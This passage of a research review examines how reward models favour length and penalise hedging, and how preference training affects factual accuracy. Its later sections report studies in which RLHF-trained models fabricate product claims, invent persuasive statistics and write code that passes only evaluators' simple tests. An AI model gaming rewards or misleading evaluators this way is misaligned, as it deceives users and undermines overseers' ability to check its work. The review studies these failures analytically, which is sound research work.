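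The win rates came from AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators with OpenAI's language models. These models may favour length themselves, as GPT-4 did in Saito and colleagues' study. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that adjusting AlpacaEval, a related automatic test, for length raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98.

A bias toward length in the judges can't fully explain these wins, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked.

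Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model is responsible. The penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the policy may have had to reach the target by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but the win rate fell to 53%. The win rate also fell on RLCD, from 64% to 51%, and barely changed on Stack.

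The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward models led to almost no improvement these judges could detect beyond what a simple reward for length achieved. Training with a learned reward model might still have improved answers in ways the judges missed, such as by getting more dates right, so the experiment doesn't show that length is all that matters in an answer.

### Why averaging several reward models isn't enough

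Averaging the scores of several reward models might hide a weakness that only one of them has. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but their scores differed much more on answers from a policy trained to score highly with one of them. Averaging scores across models helped. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries, those picked by averaging five models with different initial training won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, against 85.3% for those picked by a typical single model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models'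 errors.

Using a group of reward models didn't prevent the growth in length. In the summarisation data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but after reinforcement learning with the averaged reward, the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before. The labels also slightly favoured summaries that copied from the original post, and copying doubled as well.

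A third result is harder to trace to the labels. In data on helpful conversation, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the count gives no sign that annotators preferred them. After training, the share rose to about half, both with the averaged reward and with three of the five individual reward models that make up the average. The reward models may have associated lists with some other quality, or scored them highly in situations that the labels didn't cover.

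Simple algebra shows why averaging works for some errors and not others. Write the score from the i-th reward model as

rᵢ = r\* + b + eᵢ

where r\* is the score we want, b is an error that all the models share, such as a bonus for length, and eᵢ is an independent error that averages zero across possible models. The mean of n scores is

r\* + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while b stays the same size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of independently trained reward models grows, the policy trained on their average approaches the policy trained on r\* + b. This is the ideal policy if b is zero, but if b rewards length, adding more models only makes the reward for length more consistent.

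Comparing the scores of several reward models can't reveal b either, because they all have the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues note that disagreement between models tends to be useful near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers. But a policy can move far from the training data, to summaries much longer than the typical example, where all the models may wrongly extend the same pattern.

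### Growth in recent models

Large increases in length still occur with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. They then tested the models on two sets of chat questions.

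| Model and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

Answers at least doubled in length in every case. Scores rose sharply on Arena-Hard-Auto, where Li and colleagues didn't adjust for length. On AlpacaEval, where they did, the larger model improved only a little and the smaller one got worse. The two tests use different questions, so length may not explain all of the difference in results. But the larger model also improved without the extra length. When they scaled down the rewards of longer answers, it scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers that averaged 1,178 tokens.

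GRPO itself may also make answers longer. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), this happens when the algorithm divides an answer's credit or penalty evenly among its tokens. If a bad answer receives a total penalty of 1, each token loses 0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only 0.0025 in one of 400, so training discourages long bad answers less than short ones. Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO doesn't divide by answer length, so this mechanism may not explain the growth they saw.

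The growth also does not prove that the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers when their content is equally good, because the Qwen3 models may have earned some of their extra reward by adding useful detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some leading reward models now penalise wordiness.

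## Tests that separate length from correctness in reward models

A simple test for length bias is to score many answers and check whether the longer ones score higher. A positive correlation doesn't establish the bias, since the longer answers may be better. The correlation also may not hold among answers to the same question, which are the ones a reward model has to rank.

*One Bias After Another* shows how much this second problem matters. Researchers at Stanford used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts. The correlation between length and score averaged 0.32 in magnitude when they pooled the answers to all the prompts, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so the general level of scores can differ freely between prompts. If some prompts get long answers that all score highly, pooling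 creates a correlation that has no bearing on which answer to a given prompt scores higher.

Researchers can also try to remove the effect of length statistically. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses a regression like the one behind Chatbot Arena's style control to estimate how a reward model would choose between answers of equal length. On one set of comparisons about utilitarianism, every reward model tested favoured the longer answer, and ten extra tokens multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by two to four. Yet accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of ordinary accuracy. A preference for length lowers accuracy only slightly if the longer answer is right about as often as it is wrong, so a good score on an ordinary test doesn't rule out length bias.

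In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) extended the regression to many features. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons for 19 features. Two were the intended goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest included eloquence and positive sentiment. They estimated how many points each feature adds to a text's score when the other labels stay the same, and called this the *feature imprint*.

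Of two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, only one had HH-RLHF in its training data. That model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The other scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones. The imprint of eloquence was 0.81 with HH-RLHF and 1.40 without it. Training on human preferences can therefore reduce the effect of a stylistic feature on the reward score.

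These main estimates don't concern length or factual accuracy, and a regression can control only for labelled features. If eloquent answers also tend to be longer or more accurate, some of the 0.81 is due to length or accuracy. Revel and colleagues therefore had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect.

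### Changing one feature at a time

Rewriting an answer gives more direct evidence, because the researcher decides what changes. Suppose we write four answers about the Great Fire of London, one short and one long with the year 1666, and the same two with 1665. Then

effect of length = r(long, 1666) − r(short, 1666)

effect of correctness = r(short, 1666) − r(short, 1665)

If the two effects simply add up, the long wrong answer beats the short right one whenever the effect of length is larger.

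*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) describes a reward model that gave 4.48 points to a sentence correctly describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is a different phenomenon, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

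The researchers chose this example to make a point, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it does show a weakness of accuracy as a measure. Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher and ignores the margin, so this reward model gets full credit for preferring the right sentence to the wrong one of equal length, even though almost any change of style could reverse that preference.

### Longer rewrites and human choices

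*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests the effect of length without inserting any errors. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, then rewrote each answer to be longer, with the instruction to change nothing else. It then rewrote the longer version to be shorter. The study compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, so that both versions contain the traces that rewriting leaves, such as phrases GPT-4o often uses.

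Four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average. People chose it in 33.7%, or 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits.

The individual human verdicts are not very reliable. Three people judged each pair, and agreement averaged 71.9% on a scale where a two-to-one vote counts as two thirds and a unanimous vote as 1, so only about one pair in six can have been unanimous. But a split of 30 to 59 would be unlikely if people had no preference, so they probably did prefer the shorter version overall.

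This fits the earlier evidence that people don't reward extra words that add nothing.

The rewrites also changed some of the content. In the paper's illustration, the short answer lists the benefits of exercise, while the long one also recommends 30 minutes of aerobic activity a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that favours the long answer may be rewarding these additions. But the reward models still differed from people who saw the same additions, so the result is good evidence that the models favoured length, or what came with it, more than people did. It does not show how much weight the models gave to correctness.

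### Recent reward models that penalise length

The four reward models in that study were trained on version 0.2 of a public preference dataset from the company Skywork. Skywork's next generation of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, behaves differently in a test that includes wrong answers.

For this test, the Stanford researchers used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a small Llama model solve each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be much wordier, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

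| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model couldn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length. Its 83.7% reflects only a preference for long answers, not an improvement. It would probably also have scored a verbose wrong solution above a concise right one, but the test didn't include any verbose wrong solutions.

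The other four usually picked the correct solution when it was concise, but did worse when it was verbose. In at least a quarter of the problems, the reward model from AllenAI (the Allen Institute for AI) ranked the concise correct solution above the wrong one and the verbose correct solution below it. The wrong solution was the same in both comparisons, so the model's scores evidently reflected some difference in quality, but the longer wording outweighed it.

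Some of this penalty may be deserved, since few people want 477 words on a school arithmetic problem, and the small model that did the rewriting may have added repetition or mistakes. But a wrong answer to such a problem is of little use at any length, so it is hard to defend ranking it above a correct one because it is shorter.

The Stanford researchers suggest that developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 kept 26 million of 40 million pairs in that selection. Overcorrection is a plausible explanation, but the test didn't compare versions of the same reward model with and without the selection.

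The reversal also doesn't hold for every kind of question. Among answers to the same mathematics problem, the four newer reward models' scores had almost no correlation with length (−0.02 to 0.03). Among answers to the same chat prompt, the correlation was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for AllenAI's (−0.06). A reward model can thus penalise a padded solution and still mildly favour longer chat answers. This may partly explain why answers doubled in length when Li and colleagues trained chat models with Skywork-Reward-V2.

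### Hedged answers

The Stanford researchers used the same approach to test for a bias against uncertainty. They presented an answer either as "The answer is …" or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …", using four sets of questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A good reward model should rank the four possible versions in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

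The reward models often got the middle of this order wrong. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. On the mathematics questions, all five scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time.

The hedged version is seven words longer, so a penalty for length might contribute to its lower score. But the DeBERTa model favours longer answers and still scored hedged ones lower, which suggests that the hedging itself matters. The bias against hedging resembles the crowdworkers' greater trust in assertive answers.

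Reward models mostly penalise hedging even where they can't identify the right answer, which makes hedging less useful as a signal. On questions where the Skywork Llama model had ranked a wrong answer first, it still preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged version between 87% and 100% of the time, depending on the question set. AllenAI's model was a partial exception, preferring the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

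A small penalty for the hedge is reasonable, because a reader would also prefer a correct answer without it. But the penalty was often larger than the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer, which is evidence that the scores give hedging too much weight relative to correctness.

### Planted factual errors

The chat part of RM-Bench tests factual errors, which resemble a wrong date for the Great Fire more closely than errors in school mathematics do. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions about factual knowledge, then induced it to insert factual errors into its answers. Human annotators checked that the original answers were right and that the altered ones contained errors, which left 183 questions.

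GPT-4o also rewrote each right and wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, three at each of three difficulty levels. Liu and colleagues call a comparison Easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, Normal when the styles match, and Hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

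The table gives the accuracy of four reward models on the chat questions. The last two columns are rough calculations using the two equations from the earlier example of the annotator who usually misses the mistake. The weight on correctness is half the sum of the log odds for Easy and Hard, and the weight on style is half their difference.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Weight on correctness | Weight on style |
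|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (first version) | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-340B | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on HH-RLHF with DPO | 60.3% | 71.0% | 73.8% | 0.73 | −0.31 |

The weights describe choices across many questions, not points of reward, but they predict the Normal column to within about five percentage points.

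Skywork's model and the Tulu model trained on Arena votes both do badly when style favours the wrong answer, but for different reasons. Skywork's model ranks the correct answer first in 80% of pairs with matching styles, so it can usually tell the two answers apart, yet it often ranks the wrong one first when style favours it. This is the clearest evidence on factual errors that a reward model can give correctness too little weight. The Tulu model barely beats guessing even when the styles match. It prefers elaborate style only slightly more than Skywork's model does, but it has almost no preference for correct answers to offset this.

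The last row shows that, by 2024, a model could already score plainer answers higher. This model is a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its "reward" is calculated from how much more likely training made each answer.

RM-Bench doesn't fully separate length from formatting or correctness. Its elaborate answers differ from the concise ones in both formatting and length, so the weight on style combines the effects of both. Comparing answers in the same style doesn't fully control for length either. Concise answers average 40 tokens whether right or wrong, but detailed plain-text answers average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right. A reward model that favours length will therefore seem slightly worse at finding errors than it is.

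These are old models, but newer training on the same kind of data gives similar results. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard across all of RM-Bench, which also covers mathematics, code and safety. They credit the Skywork-V2 models with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on this benchmark, so the low Hard scores don't describe the best current reward models.

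Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy in *RewardBench 2* with 475 questions from real users. They collected answers from many language models, sometimes instructing them to make subtle mistakes. Two other language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept only the verdicts on which both agreed. A reward model must score the one accurate answer higher than three inaccurate ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

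The best factuality score they report is 87.2%, from a 72-billion-parameter model used as a judge. Skywork's V2 Llama model scored 84.6% with only 8 billion parameters, ahead of Claude Opus 4 (82.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.4%). *One Bias After Another* reports that the same Skywork model still led the benchmark's overall ranking in 2026. These scores show that good reward models respond to many factual errors.

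RewardBench 2 is less informative about why reward models fail on the rest. It doesn't match the answers for length, so a preference for long or short answers could raise or lower a score. The labeling process also excludes mistakes that the two judging models missed. These mistakes, which may include a wrong year in a fluent paragraph, are likely to be hard for reward models as well.

### Missing knowledge or too little weight

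Suppose a reward model gives the same score to two answers that differ only in whether the fire began in 1665 or 1666. If the model has no information about the date, it needs a larger base model or access to a source. If it has the information but gives it no weight, it needs different training labels or a different objective.

One useful precaution is to keep only the questions that the reward model gets right under neutral conditions. The Stanford researchers did this when they tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user. They first checked that the reward model scored the correct answer highest among several options. They then added a wrong suggestion to the question ("I think the answer is …") and checked whether the reward model now preferred the suggested answer.

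Reward models agreed with the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these failures well, because the same reward model had just ranked the correct answer first. Keeping only the questions a reward model first gets right works less well for a weak model, which will get some right by luck. The 63% comes from the DeBERTa model, which scored 26.4% overall on RewardBench 2, close to guessing. But AllenAI's much stronger model agreed with the wrong suggestion in 58% of cases. A similar test for length would keep only the factual errors that a reward model detects in answers of equal length, and then lengthen the wrong answer.

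Wang and colleagues retrained their model to rely less on style by giving some training pairs more weight and others less. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs, and hardly changed on Normal pairs (70.6% to 69.1%). The model was about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones in the same style, so many of its earlier mistakes on Hard pairs came from its reliance on style. They chose the new weights using RM-Bench itself, so the size of the improvement is less certain on other data.

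Comparing reward models of different sizes can help show whether they lack knowledge. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The best 8B model scored 74.3% on factuality, and the best 70B model scored 81.3%. Larger language models usually know more facts, so knowledge probably explains at least part of this gap. They also found that training on Tulu's preference data led to better factuality scores than training on Skywork's. Preference data is a small and inefficient source of facts compared with pretraining text, so a difference between two datasets is more likely to come from which qualities they train the reward model to score highly.

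In other cases, the reward model seems unable to tell which answers are correct. Nemotron-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Reducing the weight on verbosity wouldn't help much there, because the correctness score itself separates right and wrong answers poorly.

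A small difference in score is harder to interpret than a wrong ranking. If a reward model is only slightly more confident in 1666 than in 1665, its scores for the two should differ only slightly. The 0.01-point difference between superposition and entanglement could therefore reflect uncertainty about the physics, a low weight on correctness, or both.

We could separate these explanations by adding a reliable passage to the prompt that states the fire began in September 1666, then scoring both answers again. If the difference in score becomes large, the reward model had not learned the fact or had learned it only weakly. If the difference stays small, the reward model gives the error too little weight even when the prompt contains the correct date. The test should use both long and short answers, because a reward model might penalise an obvious contradiction in a single sentence but not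 in a well-written paragraph.

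## What happens to factual accuracy when a model is trained on such a reward

A reward model that scores a wrong answer above a right one does harm only when developers train a policy on its scores. The amount of harm depends on how far training moves the policy towards high scores and on what the policy would have written without that training.

As we saw, the best policy under this training is proportional to the starting policy π₀ times exp(r/β). Here β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model, written λ earlier, and is unrelated to Xing's attention multiplier. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the formula by rearranging the training objective for a policy π:

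average r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π\*)

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

The inattentive annotator's labels led the reward model to score a long wrong answer 0.07 above a short correct one. The best policy under this reward multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by exp(0.07 / β), where β is the penalty weight. The table assumes that these are the only two possible answers, and its last row uses the standard β from Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

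| β | Odds multiplied by | Wrong answer's share, if 20% before | Wrong answer's share, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 33% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 4.1 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.04 | 5.8 | 59% | 5.5% |

The annotator chose the long wrong answer in only 51.75% of comparisons, but training on the resulting reward at β = 0.05 raises the policy's rate of writing that answer from 20% to 50%.

The last column shows a limit on how much a mistaken reward can reduce accuracy. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in how often a policy gives a certain kind of answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the starting model gave it. If the starting model almost always dates the fire to 1666, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so a slightly mistaken reward will barely change how often the model gives that date.

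The same formula improves accuracy wherever the correct answer scores higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several new answers, increasing the number of answers led to more agreement with the mistake on those questions and less on the others.

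That experiment was about agreement with the user rather than length. The researchers had also told the model which kind of answer to write, so the 30–40% may not hold for answers a policy writes without that instruction. The experiment does show that training on one reward model can make a policy more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others.

### More claims, more false claims

A policy can also make more mistakes without any preference for wrong answers, simply because it says more:

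false claims = number of claims × share of claims that are false

If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has about an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 50 claims has about a 64% chance. A reward for length can therefore add errors even if each claim is as reliable as before.

Later sentences in a long response tend to be less reliable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. They split each biography into individual facts and had a language model check each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. For descriptions of other subjects,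 such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the 500-word biographies contain between eight and nine times as many false claims as the 100-word ones. Most of this increase comes from the extra length, which multiplies the number of false claims by five. The higher error rate multiplies it by another 1.7.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the higher error rate. Early errors didn't seem to cause later ones, since the rest of a biography was about as accurate as before when they planted mistakes in the first sentence (91.2% against 90.8%). The amount of text already written didn't matter either. The best explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several.

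The checker disagreed with human fact-checkers on about 11% of facts, which is more than the drop from 94.5% to 90.5%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though the trend would hold if the checker makes the same kinds of mistake at every answer length. The experiment also asked the model for longer answers rather than training it to write them.

### Factual errors after preference training

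In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured factual errors before and after training. They first trained Llama 2 70B to imitate answers written by people, then used direct preference optimisation, which aims for the same optimal policy as the formula above. The model supplied the preferences by rating how well its own answers followed instructions. The experiment therefore tests an AI judge rather than human annotators, but this judge also tended to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

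The table shows the average number of correct and false facts per answer on biographies and two sets of factual questions. An automatic checker called FActScore counted them.

| Training | Biographies (correct / false) | Alpaca Fact (correct / false) | FAVA (correct / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 |
| Plus preferences for following instructions | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 |
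| Plus preferences for factual accuracy | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 |
| Plus both kinds of preference | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 |

Ordinary preference training added false facts on all three sets. In biographies, answers grew by 22% and false facts by 31%, so errors also became denser. The effect of length is clearer on Alpaca Fact, where the share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but answers were 64% longer and contained 19% more false facts. The six additional true facts help a reader who wants as many as possible, but the added errors are a problem for anyone who will rely on every sentence.

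Training on accuracy preferences alone cut the errors sharply but improved helpfulness less than training on instruction-following preferences. On a general test of following instructions, a GPT-4-based judge preferred the accuracy-trained model's answers to those of the model in the second row 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained only by imitation. The model trained on both kinds of preference kept nearly all the extra correct facts and made fewer mistakes than the one trained on instruction-following preferences alone. But its biographies still contained more false facts than before any preference training.

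The counts probably exaggerate the number of false facts. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with human fact-checkers on only 70% of facts, mainly because it marks a true fact as unsupported when a particular Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. This affects every row of the table, and it could also exaggerate the increase in errors if longer answers contain more true details that the page omits.

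Human preference data may have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on its own preference data, and counted 43.6 false facts per biography. Meta's training differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the preference data.

A smaller experiment in *FLAME* shows that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can also make it less accurate. Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over biographies it had written unaided. The preferred biographies were more accurate on average (55% of facts correct against 39%), but after training, the model's own accuracy fell from 35.7% to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues think the training taught it to produce details it didn't know. When they instead ranked the model's own biographies by accuracy,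 training raised the share of correct facts from 37.9% to 41.6%. So it matters whether the model could have written the better answer from what it already knows.

### When the policy has the facts

A policy may also make false claims even when its prompt contains the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. An assistant has a table of product features, while the customer sees only the price and asks about one feature. The table lists that feature as present or absent for the cheapest product, or leaves it out.

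The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model labeled each reply to a customer by whether it said that a product had a particular feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
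| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it gave to each option. These probabilities changed less than its replies to customers, which suggests that training mostly changed what the model told people, without erasing what it could work out from the table. However, multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of a model's knowledge and may not determine its replies in conversation.

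The reward in this study was unusually harmful to accuracy. A customer who hears good news about a cheap product is satisfied immediately and discovers the truth later, if at all. Paid annotators who compare answers don't have the same reason to welcome good news, so the jump from 11.8% to 67.9% is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF. The result does show that a policy can learn to make false claims about facts in its own prompt when the reward comes from someone who can't check them.

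### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human evaluators, mentioned earlier in connection with time limits and reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks whose answers they could check automatically.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, a model based on Llama 2 7B had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes.

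The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. In training, the reward depended on just the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The resulting rewards correlated with human judgments at 0.59, almost as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

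Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, who had three minutes to judge each argument while viewing the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
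|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

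The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the outputs from after RLHF as the earlier ones. On the reading task they used their full three minutes for both, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the later outputs. Their comments suggest that the outputs had become harder to fault. Arguments for wrong answers, which before RLHF might contradict themselves or cite irrelevant evidence, became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. In one case the model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was right. The wrong programs became more tangled and harder to read, but they passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

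Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Since the training algorithm was the same, this suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the earlier results.

### The missing passages

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026 blog post track) argues that the reading experiments were unrealistic. The three researchers had planned to build on the original study and found the problems while running its code.

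Neither reward model received the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it couldn't check claims about the story. The policy received only roughly the first 480 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as insufficient. GPT-4o answered 5% to 8% of the questions wrongly even with the full text, but errors of that size wouldn't change the conclusion that most of the shortened passages were insufficient.

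A policy in this position can do little except guess and defend its guess. Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model and got policies that chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The original model was only about 52% accurate before RLHF, with two options to choose from, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take much longer inputs, and asked the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards. In the new prompts, they also told both models about a checker that marked whether each quotation appeared in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training.

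To find out how much the passages mattered, Chandna and colleagues removed them again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as it had in their repeat of the original training. In their summary, they attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but the fall disappeared even without the passages, so the newer model or the new prompts must have contributed.

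The original team replied that they had used flawed rewards deliberately, to test whether a policy trained with weak supervision would come to mislead people. They said they had neither instructed it to mislead nor directly rewarded it for doing so. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and they added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They accepted that people may disagree about how far such a set-up makes misleading behaviour intentional.

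Part of this defence is persuasive. People do judge answers about documents they haven't read in full, and a reward learned from their judgements will share that weakness. But a person with three minutes and a passage can look up a suspicious quotation, as the study's evaluators could, whereas the reward models couldn't look anything up. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the earlier research that supplied the team's human judgements gave judges other help, such as verified quotations. The defence also doesn't justify shortening the policy's passages, because weak supervision is a reason to limit what the judge receives, but not to hide the answer from the model that has to find it.

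Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentioned these restrictions. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward models' inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. Few readers would have noticed the problem from the table.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model, because each run occupied eight specialised processors for about three days. They had no human evaluators, so they can't show whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers after the corrected training. The lack of evaluators matters most for the run without passages, because accuracy stayed flat in that run, and Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat.

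For programming, the critics found that the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Such a tight limit might encourage dense, unreadable programs. But the critics didn't repeat the training, so their findings cast doubt on the increase in accepted errors from 29.6% to 47.9% but don't refute it.

### Rewards with access to the facts

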